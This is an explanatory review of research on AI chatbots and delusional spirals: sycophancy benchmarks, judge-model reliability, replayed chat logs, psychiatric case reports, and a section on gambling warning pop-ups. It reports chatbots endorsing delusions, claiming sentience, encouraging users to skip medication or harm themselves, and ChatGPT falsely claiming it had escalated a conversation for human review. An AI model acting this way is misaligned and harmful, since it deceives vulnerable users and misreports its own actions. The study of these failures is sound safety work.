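In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), a scripted user's delusion develops in four phases. In turns 4 to 6, the user voices the first delusional ideas and looks for validation. In turns 7 to 9, the user becomes more convinced of them, withdraws from other people and treats the chatbot as their only confidant. The chatbot replies to each message, and a judge model (another language model with a scoring guide) rates how far each reply confirms the delusion, whether it helps the user do something harmful, and whether it directs the user to outside support.

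The wording of the judge's questions affects how a chatbot scores. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) asks the judge whether a reply validates the user's delusion, and specifies that acknowledging emotion ("you sound scared") does not count as validation. A second question is whether the reply labels the user delusional or tries to diagnose them. A chatbot that bluntly told a frightened user they were psychotic would do well on the first question but badly on the second.

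Sending every chatbot the same scripted messages makes the comparison fair, but the simulated user cannot react to a good reply. Having a language model play the user allows such reactions, but the conversations with different chatbots soon diverge.

### Instructing the chatbot to push back

The simplest remedy is to tell the chatbot in its standing instructions not to be sycophantic. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found a more effective one in *Ask Don't Tell*, though they did not test it on delusions. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, wrote 40 yes/no questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements that varied in certainty, in whether "I" or "the user" held the view, and in whether the claim was positive or negative. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the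 440 prompts ten times, and two judge models scored each answer for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

The chatbot showed almost no sycophancy when the user asked a question, but scored 24 percentage points higher when the user stated the same claim. Sycophancy was highest when the statement began with "I am convinced", lower with "I believe", and lowest with a plain statement. The researchers then had the chatbot turn the user's statement into a question before answering it. This lowered sycophancy by 0.97 on the scale of their statistical model, compared with 0.62 for telling the chatbot not to be sycophantic. The reduction was 1.68 when a separate model rewrote the statement, so that the answering model saw only the question.

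This remedy acts on the mechanism that drives spirals in Chandra and colleagues' simulations, where the chatbot's reply depends on the view the user has just stated. A chatbot that sees only a neutral question has less to agree with. But each test consisted of a single message, and in a long conversation the earlier messages would still reveal what the user believes. None of the test questions had a clear right answer, either. The instruction also asks for a question without pronouns, which is easy for a claim about couples in general, but a claim such as "I have been chosen" loses its meaning without the "I".

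Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, tested remedies on delusions themselves, in 16-turn conversations. They drew on 40 reported cases to create 30 fictional users who believed that an AI was sentient, were emotionally dependent on one or thought they had received a spiritual revelation. Each user became more distressed during the conversation and talked of self-harm or harming others in the last four turns. In a matching set of conversations, the same users were equally distressed but had no delusions. The full study covered six models and 4,200 conversations.

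Without any remedy, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. Some models also offered help less often when the user was delusional. OLMo-3-7B suggested outside support at least once during the dangerous final phase in 66% of conversations with users who were only distressed, but in 22% of conversations with users who were also delusional. It still recognised the distress. When the researchers asked the models to assess the user's state in those last turns, the models rated distress as moderate in at least 88% of the delusional turns.

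Aquilina and colleagues tested seven remedies on the four weaker models. Asking the model to assess the user's distress before replying did not reduce confirmation of delusions. Confirmation was lower with a permanent safety instruction, but the difference could have been due to chance. Summarising the conversation first seemed to increase confirmation, perhaps because the model restated the delusion. Confirmation fell significantly only when the model assessed whether the user held delusional beliefs and wrote itself a recommendation before replying.

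That remedy depends on models recognising delusions, which some do poorly. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the turns that contained only distress. The comparison between remedies is also imperfect because the simulated user reacted to each reply, so a remedy that worked early made the rest of the conversation easier. *AI Psychosis* (2026) also reports less escalation among simulated users when the chatbot adapted its replies to a running score of the user's delusional language.

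These results suggest that a weaker model needs to be told both what to look for and what to do about it, and will still miss cases.

### Testing the product people use

Most researchers test models through an API, a connection for software developers that lacks some of the layers in the consumer product. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, published in April 2026, compared ChatGPT with the API. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user in 14 scenarios, including vaccine conspiracies, mania and pseudoscience. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT for 20 turns, and the researchers ran the same scenarios through the API. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 both ways, for a total of 56 conversations.

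GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat product, and the product referred users to help 40 times as often. GPT-5 differed less between the two and did somewhat worse in the product. Outside researchers therefore cannot adjust API results by a fixed amount to estimate how the product behaves.

In the chat product, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn and was sycophantic more often than it pushed back. The results also went out of date quickly. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the API. By October the ratio had reversed, although the endpoint's name had not changed.

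### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated user with real conversations. It used 589 excerpts, mostly about 20 messages long, from the chat logs of 18 people who had reported psychological harm from using chatbots. A model receives the conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply, which the judge scores for one of 16 behaviours. The test then restores the original chatbot's reply and moves on to the user's next message, so nothing the new model writes affects what follows.

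| Model | Endorses the delusion | Misrepresents itself as sentient | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots in the logs | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |

Each percentage is a share of replies, and each column uses conversations chosen for the behaviour it measures. In the last column's conversations, the user had expressed suicidal intent, and GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30% of its replies.

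The comparison with the original chatbots exaggerates the progress. Moore and colleagues deliberately picked stretches in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so any second attempt was likely to look better. GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, endorsed delusions less than half as often when run again. Some of that difference may be because the rerun lacked parts of the original product, such as its memory of other conversations. GPT-5.4 still did much better than the GPT-4o rerun, which is the better baseline. But newer or larger models were not always better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

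Replay puts a model into a conversation that it might never have reached by itself, which is a weakness for predicting how often spirals begin. But it realistically tests what happens when someone deep in a spiral reopens an old conversation after the company has replaced the model.

### What companies report about their own models

The 92% score that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in October 2025 comes from deliberately difficult conversations, so it is useful for comparing versions but does not measure the success rate in everyday use. OpenAI has since included similar scores for mental health and emotional reliance in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models.

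Anthropic's *Protecting the wellbeing of our users* (December 2025) shows how much the choice of test matters. In simulated conversations run by an automated auditing tool, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than the older Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions. Anthropic also used a replay method, for which Moore and colleagues cite the report, and gave the models real conversations in which an earlier Claude may have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%.

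A model that seldom starts a spiral may therefore still rarely stop one. Anthropic attributed Haiku's better result to training that emphasised pushback, which users could find excessive.

### Whether safeguards weaken in long conversations

Mehta and colleagues analysed the logs of people who had exchanged an average of about 20,000 messages with chatbots, whereas a 20-turn test has 40 messages. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out that scoring replies one at a time can miss a cumulative decline, because each reply may look harmless while the whole conversation shows a user losing touch with reality.

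The better models often become more careful over a few dozen messages. In the audit of ChatGPT's chat product, GPT-5 referred users to help more often as the conversation went on, while GPT-4o's referrals peaked at turn 4 and then declined. When Aquilina and colleagues simulated delusional users whose distress rose steadily, Claude Haiku 4.5 was suggesting support in nearly every reply by turn 8, but two of the weaker models hardly ever did. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* gave five models the history of a simulated conversation and also found that they responded differently to the accumulated context. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and the newer ChatGPT model were more restrained.

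These simulated users got worse as the conversation got longer, so the studies cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of more obvious warning signs. In DelusionEval, Moore and colleagues came closer to separating them by keeping the user's latest messages the same and adding more of the earlier conversation before them. With 350 extra messages, GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Some of that increase may be because only some conversations were long enough to include.

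Conversation length had an effect beyond that of the chatbot's earlier bad replies. After allowing for how often the behaviour had already appeared, each 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and of expressions of attachment to the user by about 6, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. There was no clear effect on sycophancy.

The companies' own figures are mixed. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and in October it reported reliability above 95% in a new set of long conversations about suicide and self-harm. In its post, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages showing a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, compared with 86% in simulated conversations of several turns and 70% when the model had to take over a real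 conversation. The three tests used different material, so length explains only part of the decline. Still, reporting only the 98.6% would give a misleading picture of the users at greatest risk.

### Checking the judge

Suppose a judge model catches 80% of the replies that endorse a delusion and wrongly flags 5% of those that do not. If a chatbot endorses the delusion in 50% of its replies, the judge will flag 42.5% of all replies (0.8 × 50 + 0.05 × 50). If a remedy cuts the true rate to 5%, the judge will flag 8.75%, and more than half of those flags will be false alarms. The measured reduction will be 79%, although the true reduction is 90%.

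Researchers can correct for this if they know the judge's error rates. They subtract the false-alarm rate from the measured rate and divide by the difference between the detection and false-alarm rates. Here that is (8.75 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), which gives the true 5%. To estimate the error rates, they need people to label a sample of replies without knowing which chatbot or remedy produced them.

The sample has to include replies written under each remedy, because a remedy can change the judge's errors. An instruction against sycophancy might replace open praise with subtle agreement, which the judge detects only 40% of the time. If the true rate were 20%, the judge would flag 12% of replies, and correcting that figure with the old error rates would give about 9%.

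Published judges vary in quality. In earlier validation work, the judge used in DelusionEval agreed with the majority of human labellers on about 80% of items, with a kappa of 0.51 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Differences of a few points between models in that test therefore deserve little weight, but an error of this size could not produce the gap between GPT-5.4 and Grok. Aquilina and colleagues' judge agreed well with people about safety but only modestly about empathy.

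Human labels have limits too. In the audit of ChatGPT's chat product, the two human graders' scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41, and each grader agreed more closely with the GPT-5 judge than with the other grader.

A second judge from another company can expose some biases. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) lists known biases, including a preference for a model's own writing and for longer answers, and repeats its scoring with a judge from a different model family. In Dubois and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's sycophancy scores were 1.44 higher than GPT-5's on the statistical scale, a larger difference than the instruction against sycophancy made. The summary accompanying the paper, the UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, reports that the choice of judge affected scores much more than the topic did. The remedies ranked in the same order after the researchers accounted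 for the judge, but scores from studies with different judges are not comparable.

### Checking the simulated user

In one conversation from the audit, ChatGPT repeatedly urged the simulated user to seek help. The user eventually agreed to call a crisis line, then kept typing while reporting an ambulance ride and arrival at hospital. ChatGPT responded encouragingly. The simulated user was also a language model, so the referral succeeded only in the sense that the model produced text about accepting ChatGPT's advice.

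A simulated user agreeing to seek help is no evidence that a real person would. A real person might ignore the suggestion, close the window or decide that the chatbot was part of a plot against them. The tests are more informative when a chatbot fails. If it tells a simulated user that the voices they hear are real, it could well say the same to a person, and the company has found the fault before anyone was hurt.

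Researchers can check how realistic simulated users are by asking people to rate them. In *Lost in Delusion*, two raters with clinical training read a sample of the simulated messages. Their ratings largely matched the intended level of distress, but agreement was lower on whether a delusion was present (a kappa of 0.57). In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), five experts rated simulated users from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had simulated them. Such ratings can identify poor imitations, but even a convincing message may differ from what a real user would have written next.

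*UXBench Pro* (2026) tests how closely simulated users match real ones. It cuts 150 real conversations at an early, middle or late point, has a simulator continue as the user, and compares the result with what the user actually wrote. It scores meaning, style and reactions to the chatbot separately, because a simulator can copy someone's phrasing and still react differently. A similar test on logs from people in delusional spirals would show whether simulators accept a reality check sooner than those people did.

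A simulator that passed would still need checking against measured changes in belief. The *Just the Facts* experiments could be used for this, because conversations with evidence lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory almost three times as much as conversations without it. Researchers could give a simulator the same people's opening statements and ratings, run both kinds of conversation and see whether it reproduced that gap. If the simulated belief ratings fell equally in both, the simulator would be responding to contradiction regardless of the reasons given, and would make a reality check without evidence look as effective as one with it.

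## Chat logs and case reports: what stopped real spirals and what did not

Chat logs and medical records show how some people responded when a chatbot encouraged a false belief. In the best-documented spirals, users who asked the chatbot whether their belief was true kept believing it. Those who recovered did so after getting help from outside the conversation, from a second chatbot, relatives or a hospital. This evidence covers few people, and most of their cases became known because they had gone badly.

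### The logs of 19 users

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, assembled the conversations that Mehta and colleagues also analysed. People who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically uploaded their logs through a survey. The Human Line Project, a support group for such people, supplied others after removing identifying details. The researchers excluded logs that they could not process, were not in English or showed no sign of delusions, which left 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people. Where they could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

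The researchers defined 28 behaviours, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. They used Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each message fitted these definitions, with the three previous messages as context. When they checked 560 of these judgements, 78% matched those of the majority of human labellers.

Gemini tended to flag the behaviours too often. In the randomly sampled half of the checked messages, it found 49 matches, while human reviewers found 25 by majority vote. The study's percentages are therefore probably too high, although the size of the error varied between behaviours.

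By Gemini's count, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and at least once in all but one of the logs. It attached grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages. More than 45% of all messages, from users and chatbots together, showed some sign of delusion, a category that includes mystical themes and claims to abilities the chatbot does not have, as well as endorsements of false beliefs.

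Contrary evidence did not always help. One user who believed the chatbot was sentient showed it articles and the opinions of people they knew. The chatbot dismissed these and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. In another log, a user's first test of an idea failed, and the chatbot told them they were still in "Phase 1 of physical verification". A failed test should weaken a belief, but this user relied on the chatbot to interpret the result.

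Two researchers read every message Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 suicidal and 82 violent ones. After suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. After violent messages, it discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 17% in one place and 33.3% in another. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Many of the others had repeated crises, so Moore and colleagues doubt that crisis-line numbers work for everyone and suggest that crisis responders join such chats.

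After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long as they did after other messages. They also tended to continue longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. The analysis accounted for how far into the conversation each message came, but it cannot show that romantic messages caused people to keep talking. Users who were already attached to the chatbot may have been more likely both to express affection and to stay.

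### Two users who doubted the chatbot

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). He came to believe that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and, with it, a threat to the world's technological infrastructure. In the transcripts analysed by Adler, the ex-OpenAI researcher, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to report security flaws to the US National Security Agency. It also led him to believe that signals from his future self proved he could not die.

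Brooks had doubts throughout. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in The New York Times that he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times and that it reassured him each time. Eventually he described the theory to Google's Gemini, which rated the chance that it was true as close to zero. Nolan also credits Gemini with helping Brooks break free.

Gemini's main advantage may have been that it had not taken part in the previous three weeks of conversation. For DelusionEval, Moore and colleagues had a later Gemini model continue existing spirals, and it often endorsed the delusion. A second chatbot is therefore most useful as a check if the user gives it the claim without the conversation that produced it.

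When Brooks stopped believing in his discovery, ChatGPT agreed with him, as it had when he believed in it. He wrote that OpenAI needed to know what had happened, and it replied that it would escalate the conversation for review. When he asked whether this was true, ChatGPT assured him that his distress had automatically triggered an internal flag and that it had triggered another one manually. A few hours later it told him that the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot trigger a human review and cannot see whether automatic flags exist.

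Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing serious psychological harm and offering his transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He asked support to send his case to the trust and safety team and received a general message about chatbots making mistakes. He tried a third time, attaching files of excerpts, but got no further.

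Eugene Torres, a New York accountant whose story Hill also reported, came to believe that he was living in a simulated reality. He changed his medication on ChatGPT's advice. When he suspected that it was lying and confronted it, ChatGPT replied that it had manipulated him. It then gave him a new mission, to expose the deception, and he accepted and carried on.

In experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, the correction that reversed beliefs came from the researchers and a separate instance of the model. Torres instead got a confession from the chatbot he had just accused, and he relied on that same chatbot to explain what the confession meant. A sycophantic chatbot may confess simply because the user now thinks it is guilty.

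### What the safety classifiers flagged

Adler ran automated classifiers on some of Brooks's conversations. OpenAI had developed and released these tools as part of research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Futurism. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. Adler told Nolan that the classifiers' signal was not connected to OpenAI's other safety measures. It is unclear whether OpenAI was running the classifiers on users' conversations at the time.

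The results show that the classifiers flag messages in a spiral, but not that they could pick one out from millions of ordinary chats. If a chatbot flatters nearly everyone, they would also flag its replies to someone who wants help with a wedding speech. Researchers would need to test the classifiers on long, harmless conversations as well. Acting only when most of a few hundred messages are flagged should produce fewer false alarms than acting on a single message, and could still leave time to intervene in a case as long as Brooks's.

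### Where a warning, a break or a referral could have acted

A warning would probably have had the best chance of working when Brooks asked for a reality check, because he was looking for a reason to doubt. An AI-identity label would not have answered his question. A behaviour warning could have told him that ChatGPT tends to agree with users, and suggested that he show the theory to a mathematician or a model that had not seen the conversation. A company could also run that second check itself by sending only the question to a separate model, much as Dubois and colleagues did to reduce sycophancy. Nobody has tested this on people in a spiral.

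Some users already know what a label or a general warning would tell them, and that knowledge does not always protect them. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical professional who had worked with large language models and understood them well. After 36 hours without sleep, she began using GPT-4o and tried to find out whether her dead brother, a software engineer, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to talk to.

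Adler recommends nudging users to end long sessions and start new chats, which would remove the earlier messages that make a chatbot likely to keep endorsing a delusion. Starting new chats may not be enough, judging by the 19 users' logs. The median conversation had only 14 messages, so these users often started new chats, although many of those chats may have had nothing to do with the delusion. One user had the chatbot write a message to preserve its personality, then pasted it into one new conversation after another. A memory feature that carries information between chats could have a similar effect without any effort from the user.

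The people around a user may struggle to impose a break. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed people who had been through spirals in *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*. Interviewees described rejecting the concerns of relatives and others, and one refused to give up chatbots because using them made the person "too productive". Relatives may also find out late. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took away her phone and found thousands of messages going back three months before she was taken to hospital. The chatbot's replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers.

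A referral can come too late. In April 2025, Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, believed that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside its software. He told ChatGPT that he planned to "spill blood" and provoke the police into shooting him. Nolan writes that ChatGPT's first replies appeared to encourage him before its safeguards activated and it urged him to seek help. Police shot and killed him the same day, after he reportedly charged at them with a knife.

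Even a patient who reaches hospital may keep consulting the chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. His partner and a friend brought him to an emergency department, where doctors prescribed the antipsychotic olanzapine. ChatGPT discouraged him from taking it and suggested other people could mistake his spiritual awakening for psychosis. He refused the drug, citing the chatbot's advice. A prompt to seek care would have achieved little here unless ChatGPT had also stopped contradicting his doctors.

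### Patients in a large medical centre's records

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They looked for AI-related words in notes from December 2022 to April 2026, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read their notes to see what part AI had played.

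This left 73 patients. For 28 of them, the notes described chatbot use that had made psychosis worse, which the researchers called AI psychosis. Another 17 had used AI in unremarkable ways, such as looking up recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

Among the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 (61%) were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of patients with unremarkable AI use and 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. Because the AI psychosis group is small, the 95% confidence interval for the 61% is wide, from about 42% to 76%.

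Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. The way clinicians take notes could also explain part of the difference. They have more reason to ask what has changed in a patient's life at a first episode than at a later admission, so they may be more likely to hear about a chatbot. The patients with AI psychosis were also younger than those who only had delusions about AI.

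Patients having a first psychotic episode may have had earlier psychiatric problems. The records of 25 of the 28 patients showed a history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients had one, although the records may include treatment for the episode itself. The researchers judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 cases and had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

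Someone who has never had a psychotic episode has little reason to set up safeguards in advance, such as naming an emergency contact or agreeing a plan with a doctor for staying off chatbots. But 24 of the 28 patients had a history of outpatient treatment, so a clinician may have had the chance to ask about chatbot use earlier.

The 28 patients were only 0.013% of those receiving mental health care at the centre, but the true figure could be much higher because the search could find only what clinicians had written down. A Danish study of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, described in PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, has the same limitation. It identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have been harmful. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, told Neuroscience News that these were only a small part of the true total. He also thought such notes had become more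 common partly because staff were more aware of the problem.

### What came before recovery

The manic man in Shah and Morrin's report improved during two weeks in hospital. Doctors had detained him under mental health law, and he then agreed to take olanzapine. He also took sleeping tablets, saw a psychologist and was away from recreational drugs. His family restricted his access to his laptop, and his care plan included "no ChatGPT". His sleep returned to normal, his grandiose ideas faded and he came to see that the chatbot had amplified them. He later stopped taking olanzapine and still recovered fully. Shah and Morrin think the drugs he took beforehand are a more likely cause of the episode than the chatbot, so he might have improved as they wore off.

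After recovering, he gave the same prompt to a different language model and got advice to see a doctor. He took this as a sign of how much safeguards matter. It is unclear whether he would have followed that advice while manic, since he was ignoring his family, friends and doctors at the time.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that coded messages online were guiding him on a mission. He spent hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which encouraged him to skip his antipsychotic tablets. His doctors switched him to a long-acting injection so he no longer had to decide every day whether to take the drug. They talked with him about the harm Noah's advice had done rather than arguing about whether Noah was right. He agreed to delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory, use the chatbot only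 for short supervised tasks and rely mainly on an in-person support group.

Over about three months he became less convinced of his delusions and expressed disappointment with the chatbot for misleading him. As part of his treatment, staff explained that chatbots are sycophantic and can reinforce unsafe beliefs. This was much like the information in a behaviour warning, but staff gave it in person, in four weekly 45-minute sessions. He was also receiving medication, and his progress closely followed his injections.

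Recovery does not always last. The woman who had searched for her brother later became afraid that the AI was taking control of her phone, and returned to hospital for three days, according to PsyPost's *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion*. She responded well to medication again and planned to use AI only for work.

Patients in these reports improved after some combination of medication, better sleep, less chatbot use and more contact with other people. Any of these could have helped, and they affect one another. Taking away a chatbot at night can restore sleep, and a patient who is getting better may lose interest in the chatbot. The reports support limiting chatbot use as part of treating an acute illness, but they do not show that a break alone would be enough. Kumari and Otermans (2026) argue in *Chatbot psychosis* that restrictions for the wider public are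 unlikely to be effective or proportionate, and recommend safer design and better public understanding.

### Why cases can mislead

Logs from people who spiraled cannot show how often break reminders work, because they leave out the people whom a reminder stopped. Suppose 1,000 people are starting to spiral, all of them see a break reminder, and it stops 400 of them. Of the other 600, 20 later give their logs to researchers. In all 20 logs, the user ignored the reminder, but that would also be true if the reminder had never stopped anyone.

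The 19-user study overrepresents failures because it recruited people who had come to harm and left out logs without signs of delusion. It can show that a safeguard failed in particular conversations, but not how often the safeguard works. Clinical case reports may instead overstate how well treatment works, because doctors may be keener to publish a recovery that followed their treatment than a case in which nothing helped. Patients also tend to reach hospital at their worst, when some improvement is likely even without treatment.

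*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts from affected people and those close to them. Clinicians judged that delusions were clearly present in 102 of the accounts, and that the chatbot had validated the beliefs in 50 of those 102. Recovery was mentioned in 8 of the 185 accounts, and continuing symptoms in 30. These counts do not give a recovery rate, because most accounts did not make the outcome clear, and the form for relatives and friends listed many kinds of harm but had no question about recovery or what had ended the episode.

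The sources also overlap. The Human Line Project collected all 185 accounts and supplied some of the logs for the 19-user study, and some of those 19 users had already appeared in news stories. When several sources describe the same pattern, they may partly be describing the same people.

Without a comparison group, we cannot know what would have happened if the chatbot had behaved differently. Mehta and colleagues note that researchers have not yet ruled out that users' delusions would have developed much the same way whatever the chatbot wrote. If that were true of a user, a less sycophantic chatbot would not have helped them, although a doctor still might have.

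Better records could reduce the uncertainty. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes how researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment histories. With dated records, they could check whether a patient's certainty began to fall before or after a new drug, a night's sleep or a week away from the chatbot. Moore and colleagues also want companies to share anonymised data on borderline cases, in which someone's use looked worrying but no harm followed. Those cases could include people whom a warning or a break stopped.

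## Gambling pop-up messages in the laboratory and on live sites

Researchers have been testing on-screen messages on gamblers since at least 2006, much longer than they have been studying such messages in chatbots. Like people in a delusional spiral, people who play slot machines or online casino games can become so absorbed that they lose track of time, and many hold false beliefs, in their case about chance. Examples are the gambler's fallacy (the idea that a run of losses makes a win more likely) and the illusion that they can control a random result. The company that shows the message makes more money if players ignore it. Online operators also record every bet, so researchers can check what players do after a message instead of relying on what they say they will do.

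Pop-up messages have moderate effects on average in the laboratory, but on live gambling sites nearly everyone keeps playing after seeing one.

### The pooled results

*The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 papers on messages that interrupt play. Some messages showed players how long they had played or how much they had spent. Others corrected beliefs about chance, or asked players whether they were still in control. The average effect size was 0.505 for behaviour (95% interval 0.256 to 0.746) and 0.413 for cognition (0.115 to 0.707). If scores follow a bell curve, the behaviour figure means the average player who saw a message gambled more cautiously than about 69% of the comparison group.

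The cognition figure is a poor measure of belief because it combines false beliefs about chance with craving, arousal, estimates of time and money spent, and memory of the message itself. A player who remembered the pop-up but still believed in lucky streaks could raise the average. There were too few studies to analyze beliefs separately.

Results also varied widely, and real differences between studies, rather than chance, accounted for about 73% of the variation in the cognitive results and 82% in the behavioural ones. The studies with effects above 1.0 all used messages about the player's own gambling, such as a notice that they had reached a spending limit they had set. Messages with no effect tended to be generic, such as "No matter how you play, you cannot influence the outcome of the game". Only two papers followed players after the session, for one or two weeks, so the averages describe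 short-term effects.

Fourteen of the 18 papers reported only laboratory studies. Bjørseth and colleagues found no significant difference between laboratory and real-world results, but this may be because a standardised effect can make a change in a rare event look large. In one real-world study, an online operator began showing a pop-up after 1,000 consecutive slot games. Afterwards, 45 of 4,205 sessions ended at that point, compared with 5 of 4,220 before. That ninefold increase converts to a d of about 1.2, among the largest effects in the analysis, although 99% of the sessions continued past the pop-up.

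### Four messages on two Danish sites

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Do Behaviorally Informed Pop-up Messages Curb Problematic Gambling Behavior?* (2023) describes two randomised experiments with 14,153 people who were gambling their own money on sites they already used. One ran for eight weeks on a casino site and the other for about six weeks on a betting site. Each operator showed some players no message and the rest one of three types:

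- The activity pop-up appeared after each hour of continuous play and showed the time, the amount bet and the money won or lost.
- Advice on healthy attitudes included "The less you play for the more you have for other things" and a reminder that a run of wins is no reason to expect another.
- The high-activity warning, used only on the casino site, told players that they were playing more than average and that their play had recently increased. It invited them to take an anonymous self-test.
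- The activity statement, used only on the betting site, summarised the previous two weeks' bets and losses at login.

The table shows how much more or less players who saw a message bet than those who saw none. Heavy players are the quarter who bet the most before the experiment.

| Site and message | All players | Heavy players |
|---|---|---|
| Casino: activity pop-up | +4.5% | −9.7% |
| Casino: healthy attitudes | +0.3% | −0.8% |
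| Casino: high-activity warning | +8.9% | −3.0% |
| Betting: activity pop-up | +2.1% | −3.9% |
| Betting: healthy attitudes | +5.5% | +8.3% |
| Betting: activity statement | +4.6% | −11.4% |

No message significantly reduced the amount players bet, the time they spent or the number of bets they placed, and none significantly reduced betting by heavy players. The only statistically significant figure in the table is the 8.9% increase after the high-activity warning (p = 0.02), although the authority wrote in its summary that no message had a significant effect.

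The warning probably didn't cause that increase. With six comparisons, one could easily be significant by chance. Only players whose activity was high and rising could see the warning, and if they made up 30% of the group, they would have had to bet about 30% more to produce the group's average increase. But heavy players, who were the most likely to see it, bet slightly less than heavy players in the comparison group.

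The results for heavy players are much less precise than those for all players. Judging by the reported p-values, the 95% interval for the effect of the casino's activity pop-up on betting runs from roughly −3% to +12% for all players, so any reduction was probably too small to be useful. For heavy players it runs from about −26% to +6%, so the pop-up might have had no effect on their betting or might have cut it by a quarter.

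Players could easily dismiss the messages. One click on "Continue", "Reject" or "OK" closed a pop-up, and the advice on the casino's loading screens required no click. None of the messages appeared during a payment. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority made the messages unobtrusive on purpose, because a pop-up that is hard to close might reduce gambling just by annoying people, and researchers then couldn't tell whether the information had helped. ChatGPT's break reminder is just as easy to dismiss.

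Both operators had also been showing activity pop-ups to all players before the experiments began, so the "no message" groups lost a message they had seen many times and may have long since stopped reading. New users, who have never seen the pop-up, might react differently to it.

### Informing players or questioning them

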